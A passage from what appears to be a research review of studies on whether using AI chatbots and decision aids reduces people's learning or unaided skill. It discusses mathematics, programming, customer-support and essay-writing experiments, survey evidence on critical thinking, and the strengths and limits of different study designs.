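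All three groups got better at the puzzles, so any harm from the cheap aid was reduced learning rather than skill decay. Scores with the aid also overstated what its users could do without it. When Wu and colleagues used scores from the middle phase to predict everyone's final performance, the predictions were too high for people who had used the aid and too low for people who had not.

### Separating starting ability from improvement

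Two people who finish with the same score may have learned very different amounts if one of them started well behind. Subtracting the first score from the last is a crude way to allow for this, because a few lucky guesses in the opening minutes make a person's later improvement look small. Wu and colleagues instead used a Bayesian model, which treats ability as something hidden and estimates it, with its uncertainty, from accuracy and speed together:

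accuracy = average accuracy + ability + noise

log of response time = average log time − ability + noise

final ability = starting ability + change

The change can differ from person to person. The model estimates how it varies with starting ability and with "solo share", the proportion of time on a puzzle that someone spends working before asking for help. Solo share is 100% for a puzzle on which the person never asks. With both measured in roughly standard-deviation units from the average, the result was:

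change = 0.67 − 0.53 × starting ability + 0.13 × solo share + individual variation

A person with an average starting level and an average solo share improved by 0.67. Someone who started one unit lower improved by about 1.20, as we would expect if weaker solvers had more room to learn. Someone with a solo share one unit above average improved by about 0.80, a fifth more than the average person.

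The number of requests for help, by contrast, was not related to improvement after the model adjusted for starting ability. If two people each ask for help once on a puzzle, one immediately and the other after trying for a minute, only the second has practised the reasoning.

The link with solo share is fragile, though. Its 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.246, and includes zero once the model also adjusts for each person's group. The experimenters also didn't assign solo shares, so someone who enjoys puzzles may both work longer before asking and learn more, for the same reason that Liu's non-users did so well.

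An earlier experiment with similar puzzles suggests that more help does not always mean less learning. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave some people an aid that revealed one object per puzzle and others an aid that revealed three. The three-object aid did not lower average performance afterwards. People who had used the one-object aid did somewhat worse than people with no aid, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.08).

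However, the final gap between people who started strong and those who started weak was wider with the generous aid than with no aid. The weaker solvers asked for help sooner and more often. Again, the experiment randomised the type of aid but not how people used it.

### Why people did worse alone

A real loss of ability is the least likely explanation, because adults do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. The people who asked for answers scored ten points lower on the final problems than on the opening ones, but two of the three final problems took more than one step, while all the opening ones took only one. The controls faced the same increase in difficulty and kept their scores level, presumably because they had improved with practice.

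Missed practice fits most of the evidence. The controls had worked through 11 or 12 problems themselves, including the one repeated in the test, while many people in the AI group had typed a request and copied the reply. Missed practice also explains why the AI group made more mistakes on the problems they attempted.

But Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool put in less effort than those who practised alone, yet wrote better letters without the tool, even a day later. The tool gave them good examples to learn from, whereas seeing only the answer to a fraction problem teaches very little.

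Liu and colleagues put more weight on motivation. They suggest that people find ordinary work slow after getting answers in seconds, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't discover what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not measure how hard the work felt or how able people thought they were.

The flat payment also made it unusually easy for participants to try less. Wu and colleagues paid 18 cents for each puzzle solved in the final phase, and their groups ended up equally accurate. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the payment, but it would be simple to repeat Liu's experiment with a payment for each right answer. The volunteer rerun approaches motivation differently, by giving some people a short exercise on mistakes and planning before they start. Its organiser calls it a demonstration, not a serious replication.

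The drop could also be a reaction to losing the tool. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Skinner's AI* compares it to a subject's response when an experimenter stops giving an expected reward. Liu's participants knew that the chatbot would be missing for some problems but not which ones. The control group also lost a sidebar, which was a sensible precaution, but losing three worked examples is a much smaller loss than losing a chatbot that answers everything.

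People had only three problems to work on after the chatbot was removed, too few to show whether they recovered. In the investment puzzle, the gap was largest in the first ten choices after the predictions stopped, as we would expect if part of the gap was a temporary disruption.

Based on their results, Liu and colleagues warn that small losses could accumulate over years of daily use. This would not happen if the losses come from a shock that wears off in a few minutes. It could happen if they come from missed practice, because a student who asks for answers every week would fall a little further behind each time. Only experiments that follow people through longer courses of learning can show whether it does.

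## Learning mathematics, programming and customer support with an AI assistant

Liu's participants lost access to their chatbot after about ten minutes of fractions, but students and employees may use an assistant for months. Three studies of learning in settings closer to ordinary school or office work had differing results. Students who practised mathematics with a plain chatbot did worse on their own afterwards, and so did programmers learning a new tool. But customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant stayed faster even when it broke down.

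### Mathematics practice in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions during one term. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

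The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. One group had only the textbook and their notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 with instructions to help the student solve the problem. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with longer instructions that included the teachers' solution, a list of common mistakes, and a rule to give hints but never the full answer.

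One problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who asked GPT Base for the answer would usually get a complete solution. GPT Tutor would reply with a question about what she had tried so far, or what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

The table adds the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average score of students who had neither.

| Practised with | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
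|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

In practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students with only books, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students with books, a loss of about five percentage points (the 95% interval runs from about one to ten). The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the students with books, and a loss of more than three points is unlikely, but none of the group's advantage in practice carried over to the exam.

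When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT Base to solve these problems, it was right only 51% of the time. By their estimates, GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points on problems it always got right, about as much as GPT Tutor did. On problems where its reasoning was always wrong, students who used it scored about nine points lower than students who had only books, evidently because they handed in many of its mistakes. GPT Tutor's advantage in practice therefore probably came from having the teachers' solutions rather than from giving hints.

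The mistakes explain less of the loss on the exam. If students had learned wrong methods from GPT Base, they should have done worst on exam problems matching the ones it got wrong, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. On problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated exam loss was still 3.5 points, although a loss that small could be chance. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a "crutch", copying answers and missing the practice. The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and its arithmetic errors, which they should have been able to spot, lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did.

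This looks like reduced learning rather than a loss of existing skills. The GPT Base group did not think they had learned less than other students, and the GPT Tutor group thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its hints and its accuracy, so the experiment can't prove which of them prevented the loss. The evidence on errors suggests it was the hints. A current model would rarely get such problems wrong, but students would then have more reason to copy its answers. The exam came straight after practice, so it is unknown whether the gap lasted.

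### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made Python functions that let a program do several jobs at once, such as running a timer while it fetches records. Participants were paid a flat $150 and had 35 minutes to write two short programs as fast as they could. They all had instructions and web search, and half also had a chatbot built on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

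The assisted group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. This gap of 17 percentage points is much larger than the 17% relative loss in Turkey (about 0.74 standard deviations compared with 0.19). But with only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 30 points.

The assistant did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. But everyone who had it completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

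Anthropic describes the participants, who were new to Trio, as "mostly junior", but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The unassisted group scored higher on average at every level of experience, so coding experience did not seem to protect people from scoring lower with AI assistance when they were learning something new.

### Finding errors in code that looks finished

The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they offer a reasonable explanation. The typical unassisted programmer ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the typical assisted programmer.

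Programmers could learn how Trio works from some of these errors. For example, Python shows a warning when a programmer leaves out the word "await" in front of certain functions, because it has prepared the function but never run it. Programmers who track down the cause learn how Trio starts its jobs, but those who paste in correct code never see the warning.

Debugging matters because companies increasingly have people supervise code written by AI, which usually looks finished. Suppose an AI leaves out "await" in the part of a shop's program that handles cancelled orders. The program works in every demonstration, but the warehouse never receives the cancellations. A supervisor who has struggled with that mistake has a fair chance of spotting it, but one who learned Trio by accepting working code may not know that a missing word can have this effect.

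Supervisors need this unaided skill to catch the aid's errors, so an aid that keeps a novice from learning to debug also makes her worse at checking its work. Automatic tests can catch some faults for her, but someone has to think of testing a case such as a cancelled order. The quiz did not ask anyone to review faulty AI code, so it did not measure how well people supervise the aid.

Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss from AI agents, which write and run code with even less human involvement than a chatbot. That seems likely, but they tested only the chatbot.

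### Six ways to use the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the assisted programmers and sorted them by how they had used the chatbot:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
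| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged 33%. Asking only about concepts was nearly as fast as having the chatbot write everything, so learning did not have to take much longer.

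These differences look large, but the groups are tiny and nobody assigned people to them. A programmer who already partly understands Trio can ask a good question about it, while one who is lost may only be able to paste in an error message. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar pattern, also correlational, in two studies of puzzle-like games. People later did better alone if the assistant had explained the state of the problem, and worse if it had told them the next move.

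People who copied out the chatbot's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but scored no higher on the quiz, so manual effort alone is apparently not enough to improve learning.

### Customer support when the assistant fails

The main evidence of lasting gains comes from a workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It used data on 5,172 support agents who answered small American businesses' questions about accounting and payroll software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes.

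From late 2020, some of the agents got an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant's developer had trained the model further on the company's chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents decided whether to use them. On average, they followed 38% of the suggestions.

Managers chose who got the assistant first, so this was not a randomised experiment. The researchers compared the change in agents' performance when they got the assistant with the change in other agents' performance over the same months. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%. Agents in their first month also improved greatly, but those with more than a year in the job did not solve more problems per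 hour, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

New agents could have produced these gains by pasting in good replies without learning anything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using outages, lasting from a few minutes to a few hours, when the assistant's software failed. If agents had only been relying on the suggestions, their chats during outages should have taken at least as long as they did before the agents had the assistant.

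During outages of the assistant, agents' chats were about 15% to 25% shorter than before they had it, a reduction of roughly six to eleven minutes for a chat that used to take 43. The reduction grew with exposure. After a month of using the assistant, agents were not much faster during an outage than they had originally been, but after three months they were.

Agents who followed the suggestions closely in their first month with the assistant became much faster during outages. Those who often ignored them did not improve, even after long access. Both groups spent the extra months talking to customers, so ordinary experience is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them closely may have been quicker learners anyway.

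The size of the retained gain is doubtful. Chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before when the assistant was working, so the estimates imply that agents were faster during outages than with its help. More likely, outages happened to coincide with easier chats, or the estimates are imprecise because outages were rare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both possibilities. The outage data also include only the length of each chat, not whether the agent solved the problem.

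The researchers did not break down the outage results by experience. It is a reasonable guess that the newest agents kept the most improvement during outages, since they gained the most with the assistant and at first followed somewhat more of its suggestions (37%, compared with 30% for agents with over a year in the job).

The agents' messages are weaker evidence of learning. After the assistant became available, low-skilled agents' wording became more like that of high-skilled agents. But those messages include suggestions that agents pasted in, so the wording could have changed even if no agent learned to write differently.

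The outages were in one respect a better test than most experiments, because agents did not volunteer for them and had good reason to keep working hard. Bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of their pay. But an outage of a few hours can't show what an agent would remember after six months without the assistant.

Gains of this kind don't always last in office work. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of non-technical consultants who could do data science with AI but no longer could when they lost access to it. The study's researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton".

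### Why the support agents kept their gains

| | School mathematics | Programming | Customer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the aid supplied | Answers, or hints based on teachers' solutions | Working code or explanations | Suggested replies and links to documents |
| What the person had to do | Write down an answer | Get the program to run | Choose or edit a reply and continue the chat |
| Feedback | The chatbot's comments | Results or error messages on running the code | The customer's reaction |
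| Exposure | Four sessions in a term | Up to 35 minutes | Months |
| Test without the aid | Similar problems, in the same session | Quiz straight afterwards | Speed of real chats during outages |
| Comparison | Students without AI | Programmers without AI | Agents' own speed before AI |

With so many differences, nobody can say for certain which one mattered, but what the aid supplied seems a good candidate. The equation 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 answers only one problem, whereas a good opening question for a customer who can't log in will work for hundreds of others. The support assistant gave new agents examples of how the best agents handled such conversations, and the cover-letter tool in Lira's experiment similarly gave its users examples. The agents' managers had little time to provide anything similar, and many only told agents to improve their numbers, without explaining how.

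Agents also had to use a suggestion on a live customer and deal with the customer's response. Those who ignored the suggestions learned less, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this is because these agents never saw how customers would have responded. A student who copied an equation got no such response, and most of the assisted programmers' code worked the first time they ran it.

The assistant normally made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, so agents still got some practice working alone, though the Polish colonoscopy results suggest that this may not be enough to maintain their skills.

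Months of exposure gave the agents time to learn. If the researchers had tested them after 35 minutes, or even a month, they would probably have found little. But longer exposure does not produce learning when people just copy answers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed a commercial mathematics platform for nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. According to Fan's (2026) summary in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, students spent less time on problems that a chatbot could easily solve. Their scores on supervised tests of what they remembered fell, while their unsupervised scores rose. The study did not assign anyone to use AI, but these changes together are hard to explain without AI use.

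Fan reviews two experiments that tested people after a delay, with conflicting results. In one, with 120 people, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied by ordinary means. In the other, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations.

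The tests measured different things. A support agent can get faster without understanding payroll software any better, and a programmer who did badly on the quiz might still have written a third Trio program quickly. Because the agents were compared with their own past performance, it is also less certain that they learned more than they would have in the same months without the assistant.

### Choosing what people practise

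In Turkey, withholding answers prevented a loss but did not produce a gain. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment that instead varied how practice problems were chosen. High-school students in Taipei took a five-month Python course with a chatbot that held back answers until they had made a serious effort. Half of them, chosen at random, got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each successive problem.

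The algorithm keeps many possible profiles of a student, each with a different starting level, learning speed and highest level the student could reach. After each problem, a language model assesses how many serious attempts the student made and whether her messages to the chatbot sought understanding or just the answer. The algorithm gives more weight to the profiles that fit this behaviour. It then simulates many sequences of future problems and picks the first problem from the sequence that should teach her the most.

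Students who got problems in an adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an in-person written exam without AI than those who got a fixed order, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The researchers say this equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, but that is hard to take literally for a change in the order of problems within a five-month course. The gain is still impressive because both groups had the same lessons and chatbot. According to The Hechinger Report, students new to Python benefited more, while those with experience did just as well with the fixed order.

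This is stronger evidence about design than the programmers' six patterns, because Chung and colleagues randomly assigned the designs and tested 770 students after months of use. All were volunteers, and another 277 dropped out or were excluded, although dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether either design was better than an ordinary course. The researchers plausibly attribute the gain to greater engagement with the practice, but they did not vary engagement independently.

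An AI can also let the learner do the whole task and then comment on the result. Fan describes a randomised trial in which 968 people practised empathetic communication while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

Such designs work only if learners don't get their answers somewhere else. The laptops in the Turkish study could open only the assigned chatbot, with staff watching, and the Taipei platform disabled copying and pasting. Shen and Tamkin had less control in their early pilots, where a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. A programmer who has a deadline and can choose between assistants has even less reason to stay with one that gives only hints.

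## Writing essays and claims about general thinking ability

The Turkish students did worse on the kind of mathematics they had let a chatbot do for them. A more alarming claim is that using AI weakens people's thinking in general. Three studies from 2025 feature heavily in this debate. One recorded the brain activity of essay writers, and the other two were surveys. Supporting the claim would require tests of abilities such as memory and reasoning, rather than a single task such as the letter search.

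### Essays with and without ChatGPT

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The sessions took place over four months, and 18 participants returned for the last one, in which two groups swapped conditions.

| Group | People | Sessions 1 to 3 | Session 4 (18 people in all) |
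|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18 | Wrote with ChatGPT | Wrote with no tools |
| Search engine | 18 | Wrote with a search engine | – |
| Unaided | 18 | Wrote with no tools | Wrote with ChatGPT |

The main brain measure was connectivity, the statistical coupling between signals at pairs of electrodes. Kosmyna and colleagues report that connectivity was strongest in people who wrote unaided, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them minutes later. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgement, reports that 15 of the 18 people in this group (83%) could not quote their essay accurately in the first session.

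Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the connectivity results are more mixed than this ranking suggests. The original study counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections may still have strong connectivity overall. In the beta band, an EEG frequency range, the same method gives ChatGPT users a higher count than people writing unaided.

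The analysis also involved up to 1,000 tests of variance. If there were no real differences, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 50 significant results. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not determine how strictly, or for which tests.

The difference in quoting is easier to believe, but it may mostly reflect who composed the sentences. Someone who takes a paragraph from ChatGPT doesn't have to find the words, and the sentences may be more complex than their own. People with a search engine also had outside help, yet they quoted their essays about as well as people with no tools, which suggests that not every kind of outside help weakens memory. The researchers also asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better test of understanding, but did not report the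 answers.

### The session in which two groups swapped

Kosmyna and colleagues describe their results as a build-up of "cognitive debt". The phrase adapts a programming metaphor from 1992, which *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces to Cunningham. In the original metaphor, a team that ships immature code takes on a debt, because it saves time now but creates more work later. "Cognitive debt" therefore implies a harm that remains after people stop using the chatbot, and only the study's fourth session tested for that.

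In that session, people who had previously used ChatGPT wrote unaided and had reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta bands, which the researchers interpret as under-engagement. But there were so few people that the comparison could reliably detect only very large differences. If each group had nine members, the true gap would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of finding it. That is nearly twice the gap between programmers who learned Trio with and without an assistant. Stanković and colleagues calculate that the whole design needed about 159 people, although they required a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which is stricter than usual.

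The session also reused topics from earlier sessions, so the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study and on a topic they had already written about. They may have found it dull, or remembered enough of the earlier essay to need less thought. The study had no group that returned to a familiar topic with the same tool as before, so nobody can separate the effect of repeating a topic from the effect of losing ChatGPT.

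The memory result from this session is in doubt because the paper reports it inconsistently. According to the abstract, people who moved from writing alone to using ChatGPT had better recall. But Stanković and colleagues point out that in the results section, the people who had just lost ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately, while the opposite appears in the discussion section. If the results section is right, people remembered an essay better when they had written it themselves, whatever they had used in the months before, which would count against a lasting effect on memory.

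*Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* (Evangelista, 2026) criticizes the study's assumptions about knowledge as well as its technical weaknesses. A brief search found no replication of the study and no formal reply to its critics.

Kosmyna's team urged caution from the start, calling the results preliminary on the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, and warning that they may not apply to other tasks. In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, they ask journalists not to use words such as "dumb" or "brain rot". In *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna told Scientific American that the study cannot address whether habitual chatbot use changes thinking in the long term.

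### Less brain activity on an easier task

Even a perfect recording of lower brain activity would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. A sensor on the thigh would show that people who take the lift use their leg muscles less than people who climb the stairs. To find out whether the lift had weakened their legs, a researcher would have to watch them climb stairs after months of taking it and compare them with people who had climbed all along.

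People writing with ChatGPT may read, choose and edit instead of composing, so we would expect their brain activity to differ from that of people writing alone. Stanković and colleagues add that lower brain connectivity may reflect shifts of attention, a change of strategy or weaker motivation.

The fourth session is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the former ChatGPT users were writing the whole essay themselves. But less brain activity can also mean that a person is working efficiently. Lower connectivity would indicate lost ability only if these people also wrote worse essays than they would have without the months of ChatGPT. According to the project's website, the ChatGPT group also got lower essay scores than the unaided group, but Stanković and colleagues see no strong evidence that using ChatGPT harmed performance and ask for a more systematic comparison of essay quality.

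Lira's cover-letter experiment showed that less effort does not reliably mean less learning. The timing of the effort may also matter. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a study in which some students had to come up with ideas before consulting a chatbot. These students did no better at the time, but gained the most on a later task without the chatbot.

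### AI use and critical-thinking scores

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, studied thinking more broadly, through surveys and interviews with 666 people of different ages and education levels. People who used AI tools more had lower critical-thinking scores, and the link was strongest among the youngest. Gerlich attributes this to cognitive offloading, the habit of handing mental work to an outside aid. In the analysis, people who used AI more also offloaded more, and those who offloaded more had weaker critical thinking.

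Dolan (2025), in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*, wrote on the news site PsyPost that the weaker abilities were "largely due to" offloading. The data can't establish that, because participants reported their own AI use, and even perfect measures of AI use and critical thinking wouldn't show which caused the other.

Putting offloading in the middle does not help, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that AI use and offloading have a correlation of 0.7, and that offloading and critical thinking have one of −0.6. If AI use causes offloading, which then weakens critical thinking, and there is no other connection between them, the correlation between AI use and critical thinking should be the product:

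0.7 × (−0.6) = −0.42

But the expected correlation is also −0.42 in the reverse direction, where poor critical thinkers offload more and people who offload more turn to AI. It is the same if a long-standing habit of offloading leads people both to use AI and to think less critically. All three explanations fit the survey equally well.

If younger people use AI more and also score lower on critical thinking for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having had less education so far, AI use will be linked to lower scores across the whole sample even if AI has no effect. The survey also did not follow people over time, so it does not show that anybody's critical thinking got worse.

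### How much effort workers say they put in

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real tasks, yielding 936 usable examples. For each example, people reported whether they had thought critically, how confident they were in the AI and in themselves, and whether six kinds of thinking had taken more or less effort than without AI. All the data were self-reported, with no test of critical thinking.

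| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Understanding and organising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Judging quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Most people found every kind of thinking easier with AI, though judging quality was the most common exception. One lawyer said ChatGPT tended to make up information that supported his case, so he had to spend time checking it.

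People said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thought. For someone with a 60% chance of reporting it, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds.

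Trust in the AI may well lead people to check less. The type of task could also explain the result, because people have good reason to feel confident about a simple request and little reason to examine the answer. One participant who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional said that critical thinking "didn't feel relevant". Rarely checking could also keep people confident, because they would find few mistakes. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation. They also noticed that participants sometimes confused reduced effort in doing the task with reduced effort in thinking critically.

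The survey therefore doesn't show that anyone's skills declined. A Fortune article, *AI might already be warping our brains* (Berger, 2025), suggested otherwise in its headline, which presented minds left "atrophied and unprepared" as the study's warning. Those words come from Lee's introduction, where they describe Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that when automation handles the routine cases, people lose the practice they need for the exceptional ones. Lee and colleagues share this concern, but they did not measure skill before or after people started using AI. A few of their participants described learning from it. One man studied ChatGPT's corrections to an important email and said that his later emails needed fewer.

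*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, proposes a "cognitive debt cycle" in which students who delegate their thinking to AI become less able to do it themselves, and so delegate more. The researchers say their findings raise this possibility. To confirm it, they would have to show that the same students' unaided ability fell first and their use of AI rose afterwards.

### Tests on an unrelated task

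A direct test of far transfer would give some people an AI aid for one task, have others do that task alone, and then test everybody's attention, memory or reasoning on a quite different task. A brief search found no such experiments from 2025 and 2026, though one may exist. The short chatbot experiments, including the one Maier and colleagues ran in August 2026, tested only near transfer.

Calculators are a partial precedent because they also took over mental work. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, two reviews that pooled 79 and 54 classroom studies found that using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. This is a good reason not to assume that handing over mental work must do harm. But the gains were within mathematics, so they are weak evidence about thinking in general, and a chatbot can also decide what to calculate, which a calculator leaves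 to the student.

A chatbot also covers far more of a person's mental work than a calculator does, so heavy users could decline broadly without any far transfer. Someone who lets a chatbot write her emails, plan her projects, check her sums and summarise her reading for five years might lose some skill at each task through lack of practice. She would then do worse on a broad test of thinking, which draws on many of the same skills, even though no loss had spread from one skill to another.

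If using AI weakened only the skills people handed over to it, they could protect any skill by continuing to use it. If it weakened their thinking in general, they would also get worse at things they had always done for themselves, such as playing chess without a computer. Gerlich's survey can't distinguish these possibilities, because it relates people's overall AI use to their critical thinking without comparing the skills they had handed over with the ones they had kept.

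## What each study design can and cannot show

Gerlich's survey could not show whether AI had weakened anybody's thinking, because it measured each person once and assigned nobody to use AI. Experiments and field studies avoid at least one of these problems but have others:

| Design | Question it answers best | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated aid | Do people catch errors? | Planted errors may not resemble a real model's | Letter search |
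| Real model output | Do people decide better with this model? | The model may fail mostly on hard cases | Investment puzzle |
| Same people with and without the aid | Do people decide better? | The aid's effects last into the unaided part | Knives in baggage |
| Separate groups | Do people decide better? | Needs many people, and the groups may differ | Swedish mammography trial |
| Reader study | Do professionals decide better on these cases? | Readers know it is a test, and targets are too common | Aneurysm scans |
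| Before-and-after field study | Does unaided skill change at work? | Other things change too | Polish colonoscopies |
| Random assignment to an aid that later stops | Does unaided skill suffer? | Usually lasts minutes, not months | Fractions with a chatbot |

Any of these designs could detect carry-over if researchers added tests on other tasks, but few have done so.

### Who is compared with whom

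With a simulated aid, researchers can show one person a right mark and another person a wrong mark on the same image. They can't choose where a real model fails, but they can have people judge those cases both with and without its output. If people make more mistakes with the output, the difficulty of the cases can't be the only reason. The design of a simulated aid can also limit what a study can test. Wu and colleagues made their puzzle aid always right so that only its price would vary, so their experiment can't show whether people catch errors.

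Testing the same people with and without an aid takes fewer participants than testing separate groups, because differences in ability cancel out. If people's two scores correlate at 0.6, this design needs about a fifth as many people for the same precision. Researchers usually have half the people start with the aid and half without it, to balance the effects of practice.

That balancing fails if the aid changes how people work afterwards. In Vicente and Matute's third tissue experiment, people misjudged 37% of the critical samples with the aid, 7% when working alone before using it and 33% when working alone afterwards. The two unaided figures average 20%, which would make the aid seem to add 17 percentage points of error instead of 30.

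In a reader study, several professionals judge the same cases, often with the aid in one session and without it in another some weeks apart. The results vary by chance with the cases chosen as well as the readers. If an aid errs on five scans, testing 50 radiologists can show precisely how radiologists respond to those five errors, but not how they would respond to others. Reader studies also tend to include far more targets than a clinic would see, and the radiologists in Evans's study missed a smaller share of cancers in a session with many targets than in their normal work.

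Before-and-after field studies cover real work over months. The aid's effect is easier to tell from other changes if sites introduce the aid on different dates, or if some sites go without it.

To measure lost skill, researchers have to randomise who gets an aid in the first place, not just who loses it later. Bauer and Liu did this, but Patton and colleagues did not. Suppose an agency gives an aid to 200 rangers who sort photographs of seal pups, then takes it away from a random half. Those who keep it are right on 88% of photographs and those who lose it on 74%. If rangers who had never had the aid would score 80%, only eight of the 14 points are a gain from introducing it, and the other six are skill that the rangers lost.

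### Too few errors to measure

The most accurate aid in the letter search was right on 95% of 120 images, so it made six errors, two of each type. A person's score on its misses could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one person finds two-thirds of unmarked targets in the long run and another finds one-third:

| Score on two misses | Person who finds two-thirds | Person who finds one-third |
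|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 times in 9 | 1 time in 9 |
| 50% | 4 times in 9 | 4 times in 9 |
| 0% | 1 time in 9 | 4 times in 9 |

Both are equally likely to score 50%, so that score gives no clue as to which of them is the better searcher.

Group averages are more informative. The margin of error for a group's average, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √[(b² + w/k) / n]

Here n is the number of people and k the number of errors each person meets. The true spread between people is b, and w/k is the luck in each person's score. The scores that Matzen and colleagues report for misses in Experiment 2 imply a b of about 0.27 and a w of about 0.15, which gives these margins in percentage points:

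| People | 2 errors each | 20 errors each |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | ±13 | ±9 |
| 140 | ±6 | ±5 |
| 350 | ±4 | ±3 |

Recruiting ten times as many people improves precision much more than giving each person ten times as many errors to find. Extra errors make each person's score depend less on chance, but people still differ in how well they search, so a study of 35 people would have a margin of about ±9 points even if each person met a thousand errors. The margin is wider for a difference between two groups, at about ±18 points for groups of 35 people who each meet two errors.

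Adding errors also makes the aid less reliable. With 20 errors of each type in 120 images, it becomes the 50% aid, which people check much more. Keeping it at 95% would require 1,200 images per person. At the five seconds per image that an unaided searcher needs, the letter search would take about 100 minutes, long enough for tiredness to matter. Patton's participants took about 45 minutes to complete 26 trials of the ship task, so 1,200 trials would take them around 35 hours.

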